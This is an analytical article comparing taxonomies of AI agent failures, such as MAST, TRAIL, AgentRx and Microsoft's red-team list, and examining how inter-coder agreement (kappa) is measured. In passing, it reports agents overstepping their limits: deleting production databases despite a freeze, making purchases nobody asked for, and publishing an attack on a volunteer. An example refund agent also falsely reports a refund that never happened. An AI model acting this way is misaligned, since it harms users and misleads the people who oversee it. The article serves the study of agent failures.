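# Why taxonomies of AI agent failures disagree, and what that does to cumulative safety knowledge

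## What a failure taxonomy is and how agreement on it is measured

A failure taxonomy is a set of named categories, usually arranged in levels, for sorting the ways a system goes wrong. Accident investigators, software engineers and hospitals have used them for decades. Researchers now build them for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service and reacting to the results. MAST, for example, sorts the failures of teams of agents into 14 failure modes, as the lowest-level categories in a taxonomy are called. But most studies of agent failure draw up their own categories, and the same event can get quite different labels in two studies. Some of that disagreement is a matter of wording, but much of the rest arises because the labels refer to different kinds of thing.

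Ladkin (1999), writing about aviation accidents, argues that nobody can learn from past accidents without finding similarities between them, despite a motto among investigators that every accident is different. On Ladkin's account, a classification of causes is useful when failures in the same class call for similar preventive measures and failures in different classes call for different ones.

### One failed run and what a label can name

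Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to refund an order and tell the customer. The agent looks up the order, calls the payment service and gets an error. It repeats the call twice, gets the same error both times, and then emails the customer that the money is on its way. The trace of the run is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. A person or model that assigns categories to the trace is a coder (also called an annotator or rater in papers). The coder works from a codebook, which contains the written definitions, boundary rules and examples.

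It is easy to record the visible symptom, which is that the customer has a confirmation and no refund. It is harder to record the mechanism, meaning the process that produced the symptom. For example, in the taxonomy of 65 failure types in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), the same failed tool call can receive different codes depending on what caused it.

| What lay behind the failed call | Mechanism | Place in the workflow | Responsibility | Where a repair would go |
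|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented a wrong argument | Tool misuse | Execution stage | Agentic | The agent |
| The request was valid but the service was down | External API or tool failure | Execution stage | Non-agentic | The interface to the service |
| The service sent a malformed reply and the agent did not check it | Both contributed | Execution stage | Mixed | The boundary between the two |

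The workflow location is the same in every row, so a coder who recorded only location would merge three failures that each need a different repair. The refund run also contains more than one thing to label. Li and colleagues would code the repeated calls as a failure of self-regulation if the agent did not use the error message, and the false email is arguably another failure. The run could add one or three to a count, depending on the unit of classification (the thing that receives a label), which can be a whole run, a step, a bug report, an incident or a harm.

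The table simplifies responsibility. Li and colleagues asked coders whether primary responsibility for a failure lies in the agent's behaviour, in external conditions or in their interaction. The answer assigns the failure to a part of the system, whereas a customer with a missing refund wants to know which person or company is accountable. A developer may still be accountable for a "non-agentic" outage if nobody built a fallback. The codebook uses "mixed" both for failures to which both sides contributed and for failures where the evidence favours neither. Coders gave that label to only ten of the study's 1,196 failures from GitHub, probably partly because the study had first split each bug report into fragments with one fault each.

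The harm a failure causes is also distinct from its failure mode. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 failure modes, and they warn that errors, harms, risks and failures of function are not interchangeable as units. Two of their examples involve much the same harm but different modes. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on changes, which they give as an example of insufficient control. A coding agent in the Cursor editor deleted another production database, with its backups, in about nine seconds, which they give as an example of the lack of any chance to intervene in time. A single mode can also cover different harms. The mode in which an agent goes beyond what the user delegated includes an agent that bought a dozen eggs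 for about $31 when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones, and an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

How a study defines "agent" also affects how many incidents it records. Wang and colleagues count as an agent any AI system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards a user's goals. Their corpus therefore includes an Alexa speaker that blasted music at two in the morning and a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. A definition based on language models and tools would exclude both.

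### Fault, error and failure

Engineers use stricter terms for the path from cause to symptom. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never affect the delivered service.

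Suppose the payment tool's description in the refund run gave the wrong format for order numbers. This fault had no effect until the agent had to issue a refund. Once active, it led to an error, a state in which the agent's working notes listed a refund that had never happened. The failure occurred when the email went out, which the owner could have prevented by reading the draft and stopping it.

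The chain also repeats at every level, because the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. If the payment service goes down, the outage is a failure for its engineers but an external fault for the agent's developer. Ladkin argues similarly about aircraft that whether an analyst sees a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst has divided the system into parts, and that no division is given in advance. One researcher may draw the system boundary around the language model alone, another may include its tools, and a third may also include the user, so all three can read the same trace correctly and report different faults.

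Avižienis and colleagues add that a service can also fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This matters a lot for agents, because their specification is often a sentence or two typed by a user. An agent that does what the user literally asked but not what the user wanted has failed in this sense.

### How an action looks and what caused it

Erik Hollnagel, a researcher on human error, borrowed two terms from biology for a similar purpose. The phenotype of an erroneous action is how it looks from outside, and the genotype is what caused it. *Behind Human Error* (Woods et al., 1994) illustrates the difference with operators who keep confusing two switches. "Confused switch A with switch B" describes the phenotype. The genotype may be a slip, in which the person intended the right action but did something else, or a mode error, in which the action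 would have been right if the machine had been in the state the person assumed. According to the book, formal reporting systems typically sort errors by phenotype only.

Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, compares Hollnagel's list with the psychologist James Reason's classification by cognitive cause. Hollnagel's basic phenotypes include omission, repetition, starting too early and intrusion (performing an unplanned action), and an observer who has the plan and a record of what happened can spot all of them. Reason separates slips of attention from mistakes, which occur when a person applies the wrong rule or lacks the knowledge to form a proper plan. In Reason's scheme, a person may omit a step because an interruption drew attention away or because of a badly timed check on progress, so the omission phenotype has at least two possible causes. Bolton reports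 that analysts use the phenotypes mainly to detect or simulate errors, and Reason's causes to design systems that avoid them. Bolton also finds the boundaries between Reason's types of slip fuzzy.

Studies of agents face the same choice. Any coder can see that the three identical payment calls are a repetition on Hollnagel's list, but the trace may not show why the agent repeated them. The error message may have dropped out of the text the model was working from, or the developer's instructions may have required two retries. Wang and colleagues based their modes on observable evidence and declined to infer intentions or mental states. Li and colleagues try to name mechanisms, using the logs, comments and fixes that developers leave in bug reports. Coding based on observable evidence is easier to check, while naming mechanisms takes more inference but comes closer to what an engineer needs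 for a repair.

### Cohen's kappa

Reliability is the extent to which different coders give the same case the same label. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two coders agree, but some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the improvement on chance, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the coders agree less than chance would predict. Suppose two coders sort 100 failures into "planning" and "not planning".

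| | Coder B: planning | Coder B: not planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: planning | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Coder A: not planning | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The coders agree on 45 + 25 = 70 cases, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each coder uses "planning" for 60% of the cases. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both choose "planning" 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time and both choose "not planning" 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375, a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Both coders report 60 planning failures, so a reader who saw only the totals would miss that they disagree about 30 cases.

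Raw agreement misleads most when a category is rare. Suppose two coders review 100 failures for unauthorised actions. Both find one in 2 failures, and neither finds one in 90. The remaining 8 are split evenly between failures where only the first coder finds one and failures where only the second does. Observed agreement is 0.92. But each coder uses the category for only 6% of cases, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, and kappa is 0.033 / 0.113, or about 0.29. Of the ten failures that either coder put in the category, they agreed on two. A third coder who answered "no" for every case would agree with each of them 94% of the time, more often than they agree with each other, but would have a kappa of 0.

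Correcting for chance agreement makes kappa depend on how common a category is in the sample, as well as on how well people code. If two coders each label 90% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of cases however common the category is. With the same coders and codebook, their kappa is 0.64 if half the failures belong to the category, but about 0.25 if one in twenty does. A higher kappa in one study than in another is therefore weak evidence of a better taxonomy unless the samples are alike.

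Studies also calculate kappa for different kinds of coding decisions. Wang and colleagues allowed an incident to have several failure modes, so they treated each mode as a yes-or-no decision and calculated a separate kappa for it. Li and colleagues assigned each failure one of 65 types and calculated a single kappa for that choice, plus separate kappas for stage, capability and source. For more than two coders, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, a related measure.

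### Reliability and validity

Validity is whether a label picks out something real and relevant, such as the actual cause of the failure. Low reliability, meaning poor agreement between coders, limits how accurate their labels can be. In the planning example, if each failure has one right answer, at least one coder is wrong in each of the 30 disputed cases, so the two coders' average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Good agreement does not guarantee accuracy, though, because both coders can choose the same wrong label.

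A coding rule can lead coders to agree on a stage even when it isn't where the failure began. Li and colleagues tell coders to record the stage at which the defect entered, if there is evidence of it, and otherwise the stage at which it first became visible. This is a sensible instruction, and it helps coders converge. But when there is no evidence of where the defect entered, they converge on where it surfaced, and the kappa for stage is the same whether or not the defect also began there.

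Coders can also share a bias. *Behind Human Error* stresses that sound decisions can precede bad results and that flawed decisions often do no damage. People who know the outcome still judge the decisions by it. When two coders read the trace of a failed run, both usually know that it failed, so they may fault the same step even if neither would have questioned it in a successful run.

To test validity, researchers need evidence beyond another coder's judgment. For instance, they can repair the supposed cause and run the agent again. But a category may be useful before it is fully proven. Ladkin describes the investigation of two crashes and a near-loss involving Boeing 737s, in which laboratory work exposed several ways the rudder system could fail. People in the industry still disputed whether the evidence established the cause of the accidents. The rudder unit was redesigned anyway, because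 the weaknesses were real whatever had happened on those flights.

### Taxonomies, ontologies and reporting formats

Proposals for a common language of agent failures can mean at least three things, including a shared taxonomy and a shared ontology. A shared taxonomy would give every study the same categories. A shared ontology would be an agreed set of concepts, definitions and relations for describing failures. The scheme of Avižienis and colleagues comes close to an ontology because it states how its terms connect: faults cause errors, errors may lead to failures, and a component's failure becomes a fault in the larger system. Two research teams could accept these concepts and relations and still keep different lists of failure modes. The same work also contains a taxonomy, which classifies faults from eight viewpoints and identifies 31 likely combinations out of 256 conceivable ones.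 Agreement on the concepts came slowly. A joint committee began the effort in 1980, a book followed in 1992, and in 2004 the definitions of dependability in existing standards still differed from the one the group proposed.

A reporting format is more modest, since it specifies the facts a report must contain and can leave classification to later readers. Civil aviation has standard section headings for the factual part of an accident report. A format for agents might require the model version, the tools and permissions the agent had, and the last point at which a person approved its actions. The lack of such a format limited Wang and colleagues, who divided autonomy into just two bands, low and high, because incident reports rarely documented approval requirements, background execution or the scope of an agent's actions consistently enough for finer coding. Agreement on categories could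 not have recovered the finer distinctions from reports that omitted these facts.

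## What the published taxonomies classify

Published taxonomies of agent failure have between six and 65 categories, and no two divide failures in quite the same way. Some of the differences are only in the names. Others come from decisions researchers made before naming the categories, such as whether anything in a run can count as a failure if the run ends well.

### What counts as a failure and what receives the label

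Cemri, Pan and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced MAST in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), and later papers usually compare their own schemes with it. In MAST, a run fails when the team of agents does not achieve the objectives of its task. The labels apply to the whole run. A coder decides whether the trace contains each of the 14 modes, so a run can have several, and *MAD*, the public dataset of 1,642 traces, records a 0 or a 1 for every mode. The percentages reported for the 14 modes add up to 100, so they must be shares of all labels, not of runs. Step repetition is the most common label at 15.7%, but readers cannot tell from that figure how many runs contained a repetition.

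*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) classifies a much smaller unit. Four annotators with software debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 traces, between five and six per trace on average, and tied each one to the logged operation where it occurred. Each error has a category, a quotation from the trace as evidence and an impact rating. One published example is a low-impact formatting error in which the agent printed the first 20 characters of a directory listing instead of the first 20 entries. An error does not have to affect the outcome to be included, so in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, TRAIL collects errors, some of which never lead to a failure.

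*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) classifies 170 failed runs in two passes. Annotators first marked every point at which the agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome. They then identified the critical failure, the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover, and only that failure determined the run's category. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents browse the web and handle files, the annotators found 295 failures, but only the 44 critical ones entered the reported distribution of root causes.

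*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) also looks for a single point in the run. It breaks each task into subtasks and defines the failure as the first unsuccessful one. Moving tomorrow's flight to the cheapest option, for example, involves retrieving the customer's profile, listing the reservations, finding the cheapest alternative and changing the booking. A mistake does not count if the agent corrects it and it has no effect on the outcome.

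The Aegis and AgentRx rules will often select the same moment, but they can differ because the AgentRx rule is ambiguous. Barke and colleagues describe the critical step both as the first *unrecoverable* failure and as the earliest failure from which the agent *does not recover*. Suppose an agent misreads a price at step 4 and ignores a good chance to notice the mistake at step 9. The run was still recoverable until step 9, so a coder who follows the first wording may label the missed chance, while a coder who follows the second will label the misreading.

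Studies based on bug reports have no complete agent runs to label. Li and colleagues found qualifying failures in 467 GitHub issues and proposed code changes. Before assigning categories, they split these documents into single faults, which gave 1,196 failures, about two and a half times as many as counting each document once.

Wang and colleagues define a failure as a breakdown in the interaction between a person and an agent that has negative consequences for the people who use or encounter the agent. They rejected 52 candidate incidents because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and another 68 because the problem had arisen outside the interaction.

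In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy of ways an agent could fail, whether or not those failures had been recorded. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, compiled the list so that engineers can look for these failures before release.

| Taxonomy | What counts as a failure | What receives the label | Labels allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | The agents miss the objectives of the task | The whole run | Any of 14 modes |
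| TRAIL | An error in reasoning, planning or execution, whatever the outcome | A place in the trace | One category per error, with no limit on errors |
| AgentRx | A point without progress toward a correct outcome | The critical step of a failed run | Exactly one of nine categories |
| Aegis | The first unsuccessful subtask | That subtask | One of six modes |
| Li and colleagues | A fault that a bug report or a paper describes | An episode with one fault | One of 65 types, plus one source, stage and capability |
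| Microsoft | A possible loss of security or harm to people | A weakness in a design | As many as apply to the system |
| Wang and colleagues | A breakdown between person and agent that has bad consequences | A reported incident | Any of 12 modes |

### Axes, sources and purposes

MAST has three broad categories. System design issues include disobeying the task's requirements, repeating steps and not recognising that the task is complete. Inter-agent misalignment covers trouble in communication and coordination, and task verification covers stopping too early or checking the result badly. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from the limits of the underlying language model, but they concentrated on patterns that a better arrangement of the agents could improve. They also tested such improvements, including one in ChatDev, whose agents play staff in a software company.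 One agent could end a conversation without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive, and giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% rise in the success rate.

The intended repair shapes the categories even more directly in Aegis. Song and colleagues wanted to improve the agent's environment, such as the databases and file systems it calls, without changing the agent. They therefore separate failures to gather information, which an environment can address by showing more, from failures to process it, which an environment can address by taking over calculations or rule checks. Five of the six failure modes have a matching change to the environment, but they offer no direct remedy of this kind for failure to follow the user's instructions. Across three models, the changes raised success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% on average.

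TRAIL sorts errors into reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. It tests model judges, which are language models asked to find and name the errors in a long trace. To give the judges errors to find, Deshpande and colleagues provoked some, for instance by limiting the length of an agent's output. How often each category occurs in TRAIL therefore depends partly on how they provoked errors.

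Li and colleagues record the workflow stage and the capability involved alongside the type of failure. They class choosing the wrong algorithm as a reasoning failure and a malformed command as a failure of actuation, their word for carrying out actions. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), which also uses GitHub reports, instead has separate lists of fault types, symptoms and root causes. It covers 385 faults from 40 software projects. Its 34 fault types follow the architecture of the software, so that a developer can connect a fault with a component. The researchers gave each fault an entry from all three lists, which let them look for combinations. Failed requests involving authentication, for example, tended to go with code that handled expired credentials badly.

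The same taxonomy can produce different category counts depending on where the cases come from. Failures of an external tool or service make up 2.8% of the records that Li and colleagues drew from research papers, but 26.3% of their GitHub records. Planning failures make up 8.1% of the records from papers and 0.7% of those from GitHub. Li and colleagues warn that the gap may reflect what each source makes visible. A developer whose payment service has gone down has a reason to file a report and an error message to include in it, whereas a poor plan may leave no such evidence. In AgentRx, the counts also vary with the kind of task. Missing information from the user was the critical failure in a third of the failed retail customer-service runs and in none of the Magentic-One runs. Safety policies or access restrictions blocked the agent in about a fifth of the Magentic-One runs and in none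 of the retail ones.

Microsoft's list separates security failures, in which a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones, such as bias, that matter more once a system can act. The first version was largely a forecast, based on the company's own red-team exercises, consultations with its other teams and interviews with outside practitioners. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the June 2026 revision, which is based on a year of exercises against deployed agents. Those exercises confirmed some of the predictions and disproved others.

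The revision adds seven categories, which broadly cover compromised third-party components, redirection of an agent's goal, false claims of authority between agents, deceptive visual content, gradual contamination of a session, abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools, and disclosure of an agent's internal design. Several of these describe how an attacker gets in, while goal redirection describes what the attacker achieves, so one attack could plausibly belong in two categories. This overlap does little harm in threat modelling, where engineers check whether each problem could arise in their system, but it would distort a count of incidents.

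| Taxonomy | Main axis | Source of cases | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Design, coordination between agents, verification | Runs of seven multi-agent systems, mostly on benchmarks | Improve the design of multi-agent systems |
| TRAIL | Reasoning, planning, execution | Runs on research and software-repair tasks, some with added constraints | Test how well models find errors in traces |
| AgentRx | Reason for the critical failure | 170 failed runs in 11 settings | Diagnose failed runs automatically |
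| Aegis | Gathering information, using it, running out of turns or tokens | 142 failed runs of single agents | Improve the agent's environment |
| Li and colleagues | Mechanism, responsibility, stage, capability | 397 records from papers and 1,196 from GitHub | Direct engineers to the part that needs repair |
| Microsoft | Safety or security, new or existing | Red-team exercises, consultations, interviews | Anticipate attacks and other hazards in a design |
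| Wang and colleagues | Point in the interaction, degree of autonomy | 695 incidents in public repositories | Help designers decide what users can safely delegate |

### One failed login under several schemes

Cemri and colleagues illustrate MAST with a short exchange in which a Phone Agent does not tell a Supervisor Agent what format a username must have, and the Supervisor Agent does not ask. Repeated login attempts fail, and the task fails too. The published label is mode 2.4, information withholding.

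That code comes from MAST's own annotations. Nobody has published codes for this run under the other schemes, but their definitions allow a fairly good guess.

| Taxonomy | Probable code | What the code fastens on |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Information withholding; a coder could add failure to seek clarification and step repetition | The exchange between the agents |
| TRAIL | Authentication error at each refused login, and resource abuse for the repeated calls | The calls to the service |
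| AgentRx | Invention of new information, or invalid invocation | The point at which the run was lost |
| Aegis | State-space navigation failure | The information the agent did not obtain |
| Li and colleagues | Tool misuse for the wrong username, and a self-regulation failure for the retries | Two separate faults |
| Wang and colleagues | None, unless a person suffered some consequence | The effect on the user |

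The AgentRx label "Invention of New Information" fits the Phone Agent's silence, even though no agent invented anything, because Barke and colleagues define it to include omitting relevant information without justification. Whether a coder should choose it depends on the ambiguity about recovery. The Supervisor Agent could have asked for the format after the first refusal, which would make the run recoverable at that point and move the critical step to a later login. That login would probably count as an invalid invocation, a category for malformed inputs and values that a tool rejects. AgentRx allows only one label, so the coder has to choose between the two.

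In Aegis, the first unsuccessful subtask is finding out the username format. Because the scheme covers single agents, a coder would have to treat the Phone Agent as part of the environment, along with the databases and the file system. The natural fix is then to make the environment reveal the format sooner. MAST also focuses on this missing information, but treats it as something one agent should have told another. Cemri and colleagues argue that such failures call for agents that can better infer what other agents need to know.

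TRAIL has no category for withholding information. A coder could perhaps use its category for task orchestration errors, but the refused logins are much easier to see, provided that the service returned a standard code for refused access. If the service also returned a message explaining the format, the category for misinterpreting a tool's output would apply too. The TRAIL dataset could then contain half a dozen entries for a run that gets one label under MAST.

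Wang and colleagues would probably discard the case, because the breakdown is between two agents. If the repeated attempts had locked the user out of the account, the incident would qualify. A coder might then record that the user could not see what the agent was doing, or had no effective way to repair the damage. The username format would not appear in the coding.

### Differences of wording and differences of substance

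Some of these disagreements are only differences in wording. "Misinterpretation of Tool Output" in AgentRx and "Tool Output Misinterpretation" in TRAIL are the same idea. MAST's category for repeated steps overlaps heavily with the repeated tool calls that TRAIL labels resource abuse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses 26 lowest-level labels for 3,211 failed runs. One of them, "poor information sharing", sounds very close to MAST's information withholding. Both are among the rarest labels in their taxonomies, with information withholding making up 0.85% of the total in MAST.

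A category's name can also change while its content stays broadly the same. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists the first category of MAST as "Specification Issues", whereas the current version of MAST uses the name "system design issues".

Taxonomies can also use the same name or code for different failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) refers to MAST's mode 2.4 as "state desynchronization", in which agents settle on different interpretations of the same target. This can happen even when the agents have shared everything they know, so pooling the 2.4 labels from the two papers would combine different failures. The term "root cause" also varies in meaning. In AgentRx, it is the category of the critical step, such as a misread tool output. Shah and colleagues use it for something in the software that a developer could correct,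 most commonly a mismatch between the data format that one component produces and the format that another expects.

The MAST and TRAIL codes for the login differ in substance because they describe different events in the same run, and both can be correct. Translating "authentication error" into "information withholding" would usually be wrong, since logins fail for many reasons that don't involve another agent. A researcher would have to go back to the trace to get from one label to the other.

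The schemes also differ over whose interests define success. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. The researchers define 20 failure modes by the interests and instructions of each agent's principal, the party it represents, and by the rules of the exchange. An agent acting for an outside law firm, for example, may be obliged to keep a document from its counterpart. If the Phone Agent and the Supervisor Agent had belonged to different companies, one of them might have been right to stay silent about the login, and the other might have failed by not finding out its counterpart's terms. Shekkizhar and colleagues also point out that an agent can leak confidential data on the way to a correct result, which their scheme counts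 as a failure even though the agents achieved the task's objective.

Microsoft's revised list also includes disclosing details about an agent's tools and their expected inputs, since an attacker can use them. The required format of a username could well be such a detail. MAST counts withholding it as a failure, while Microsoft's list would count giving it to the wrong party as one. The lists don't contradict each other, because MAST assumes the agents are colleagues and Microsoft has to assume that some parties are hostile. But a coder who didn't know the relationship between the two agents couldn't tell which list applied.

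### Why researchers build new schemes

Cemri and colleagues present MAST as the "first empirically grounded taxonomy" of failures in multi-agent systems, but acknowledge that it may not be exhaustive. Later papers mostly accept its importance but disagree about what it lacks.

| Work | What the work finds missing in MAST |
|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Failures of execution, such as errors from external services |
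| Shah and colleagues | A link between failures and the components of the system |
| Li and colleagues | Single-agent tool use, infrastructure and responsibility |
| Wang and colleagues | Coordination with people |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Agents with conflicting interests |
| *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* | Failures that arise after the design stage |

Most of these descriptions are roughly accurate. None of MAST's 14 modes covers an outage, for instance, so the refund agent whose payment service went down would be hard to classify. Deshpande and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that MAST deals only with reasoning and coordination, since it also has a category for verification. Li and colleagues supported their claim of a gap by mapping their own types onto MAST's modes and counting the failures left over.

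*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* makes a claim that is harder to defend, that MAST is a list of design-time failures such as ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles. Yet Cemri and colleagues state that even the failures in their design category occur during execution, and the coordination category consists of things agents do to each other during a run. *Silent Failure* also reports that its new types "map cleanly" onto another taxonomy from 2026, which has four layers. If so, it is not obvious why the field needs both.

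Claims to be first tend to be narrow. Barke and colleagues say they are the first to offer a benchmark for attributing the first unrecoverable failure, but they also name an earlier dataset, Who&When, that already labeled the responsible agent and the step at which it failed. They justify a new benchmark on the grounds that Who&When sometimes labels a step from which the agents later recover. In one run, the agents successfully switched from browsing the web to reading files after the labeled step. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file or its location. This is a reasonable objection to the choice of step, but it doesn't affect which categories the step should go into.

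Researchers have an obvious incentive to create their own taxonomies. The papers on MAST, TRAIL, AgentRx and Aegis, and those by Li and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, all list a taxonomy among their contributions. A paper that applied existing categories to new traces would have one fewer contribution to list. This doesn't prove any particular author's motive, and several of these groups also released datasets or tested repairs that are valuable regardless of the merits of their categories.

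The usual research method, like the incentive, encourages new taxonomies. Several of the teams used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers read cases without a prior list, write short descriptions of what they see, and merge these into categories until new cases add no more categories. This suits a field with no established categories, but a team that sets existing lists aside at the start will nearly always end up with its own. For example, when Barke and colleagues added runs from the MAST dataset to their benchmark, they had their annotators label those runs under the AgentRx categories.

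When new cases stop adding categories to a taxonomy, that does not show that another team would arrive at the same categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that samples of just 50 traces contained all six of its top-level categories and all 11 at the next level, and takes this as a sign that the broad structure of failure is fairly stable. The test measures how soon the labels of a finished scheme appear in samples of the data behind it. Another scheme for the same 3,211 runs, with six different top-level categories, could pass equally well.

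A new taxonomy is justified when it serves a different purpose, which can be judged by Ladkin's criterion from aviation that failures belong in one class when they call for similar preventive measures. Song and colleagues meet that standard. They object to giving a failed task one broad label such as "incorrect information retrieval", because the agent may have misread a tool's response, missed a piece of data or misunderstood the task, and each calls for a different change to the environment. Wang and colleagues separated incidents in which the user had no chance to intervene from those in which the user tried and the agent carried on. That distinction helps someone designing controls but would be little use to someone debugging a database call. The Microsoft red team's list and the nine categories of AgentRx, most of whose authors also work at Microsoft, hardly compete, since the first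 helps engineers anticipate attacks and the second explains runs that have already failed. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) takes the argument to its limit by generating a separate vocabulary for each system, though it calls MAST the reference catalogue.

A difference in purpose does not always require different categories. Deshpande and colleagues needed labels at particular places in a trace, and Barke and colleagues needed one label at the critical step. Both requirements concern where a label goes, so both groups could have used MAST's modes and added entries for the service errors and access restrictions that MAST lacks. Their counts would then have shared at least some categories with the earlier study.

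## How well coders agree in the study that built the taxonomy

Even two studies that both used MAST's categories would have comparable counts only if their coders applied the categories the same way. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, which is high for a scheme with so many categories. That figure comes from ten traces and three coders who had just revised the definitions together.

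### From 0.24 to 0.88

Six experts first read roughly 150 traces from five multi-agent systems and noted the failures they saw. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. Three coders then worked separately to test the resulting list of failure modes in rounds of five traces.

The coders' kappa in the first round was 0.24, which Cemri and colleagues call very weak. The coders discussed their disagreements until they agreed on every mode in every trace. As they went, they reworded definitions and split, merged, added or deleted modes. They then coded five new traces, one from each system, and reached 0.92. Another five traces, coded with the same version of the list, gave 0.84, and the published 0.88 is the mean of these two results. A later round on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems not used to build the scheme, gave 0.79.

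| Round | Traces | Modes in the list | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Second | 5 new ones | 17 | 0.92 |
| Third | 5 new ones | 17 | 0.84 |
| Unseen systems | About 6 | 14 | 0.79 |

The list was still changing during these rounds, so the 0.88 measures agreement on a longer list than the published one. Only the 0.79 measures agreement on the final 14 modes. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an earlier workshop version of the study, has 18 modes in four categories. A diagram in the March 2025 version of the paper shows another list, with 15 modes. In that list, a run in which nobody checks the result belongs under "No or Incorrect Verification". The final list groups missing checks with incomplete ones, under "No or Incomplete Verification", and has a separate mode for incorrect verification.

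The samples are also very small. With 17 modes and five traces, each coder makes 85 yes-or-no decisions in a round, and most answers are no. If about 16% are yes, roughly the rate the study's other figures imply, two disagreements between a pair of coders give a kappa of about 0.91 and four give about 0.82. The gap between the second and third rounds therefore amounts to about two decisions. The rise from 0.24 is much too large to come from so few decisions, since a kappa that low would take about 18 disagreements in 90 decisions.

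### What agreement after joint revision shows

Cemri and colleagues were right to use new traces in each round, because coders who went back to the five traces they had just discussed could have repeated the agreed answers from memory. The result shows that three people can reach a common understanding of the failure modes and apply it to runs they have not seen, which is an achievement given that their agreement started at 0.24.

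Agreement among coders who have discussed cases together doesn't show how much of their shared understanding is in the written definitions. MAST defines incomplete verification as "(partial) omission of proper checking" and incorrect verification as a failure to "adequately validate or cross-check crucial information". Suppose a reviewing agent checks only that a chess program compiles, and the program breaks the rules of chess. Either definition seems to fit. Cemri and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate incomplete verification, and coders who had discussed it would all remember that choice. A newcomer with only the two definitions might well choose incorrect verification.

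Revision can also raise kappa by removing detail. If coders keep confusing two modes, merging them removes the disagreement, but also a distinction that might have mattered for repairs. Some merging is sensible, because a distinction nobody can apply is of little use. But a higher kappa doesn't show whether the definitions became clearer or just coarser.

The obvious next test is to give the finished codebook to people who did not help write it. The next section covers attempts to do this.

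### The model judge

Cemri and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to label the rest of their traces, so they gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions of the failure modes and compared its labels with those of the human coders. o1 reached a kappa of 0.58 without examples and 0.77 when its instructions included worked examples.

| Instructions to o1 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
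| Definitions only | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that the human coders also gave, and recall is the share of the humans' positive labels that the judge also gave. Even with examples, o1 missed nearly a quarter of the modes the humans found. The 94% accuracy looks better only because most of the answers are no. Based on the figures in the bottom row, a judge that always answered no would have scored about 84%.

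The comparison set was small here too. The introduction to the March 2025 version lists ten traces, but the methods section identifies the set as the third round, which had five.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, applies MAST to its own failed runs and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. It cites MAST's 94% and 0.77 as a reference point, but the two percentages measure different things. The 94% includes agreement on the many modes that are plainly absent from a run, while the 87.5% counts only agreement on one label out of 14. The 87.5% could therefore easily reflect better coding than the 94%.

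### Why the paper prints two distributions

The MAST paper gives two different sets of percentages for how common its three categories are. In the April 2025 version, the main figure gives about 42%, 37% and 21%, while the diagram of the method gives 37%, 31% and 31%. The second set is from March, when the study covered 151 traces, and Cemri and colleagues updated the main figure but not the diagram. The October version, with 1,642 traces, has new percentages in its main figure but still has the March ones in the diagram.

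| Version of the paper | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 37.17% | 31.41% | 31.41% |
| April 2025 | 41.77% | 36.94% | 21.30% |
| October 2025 | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.5% |

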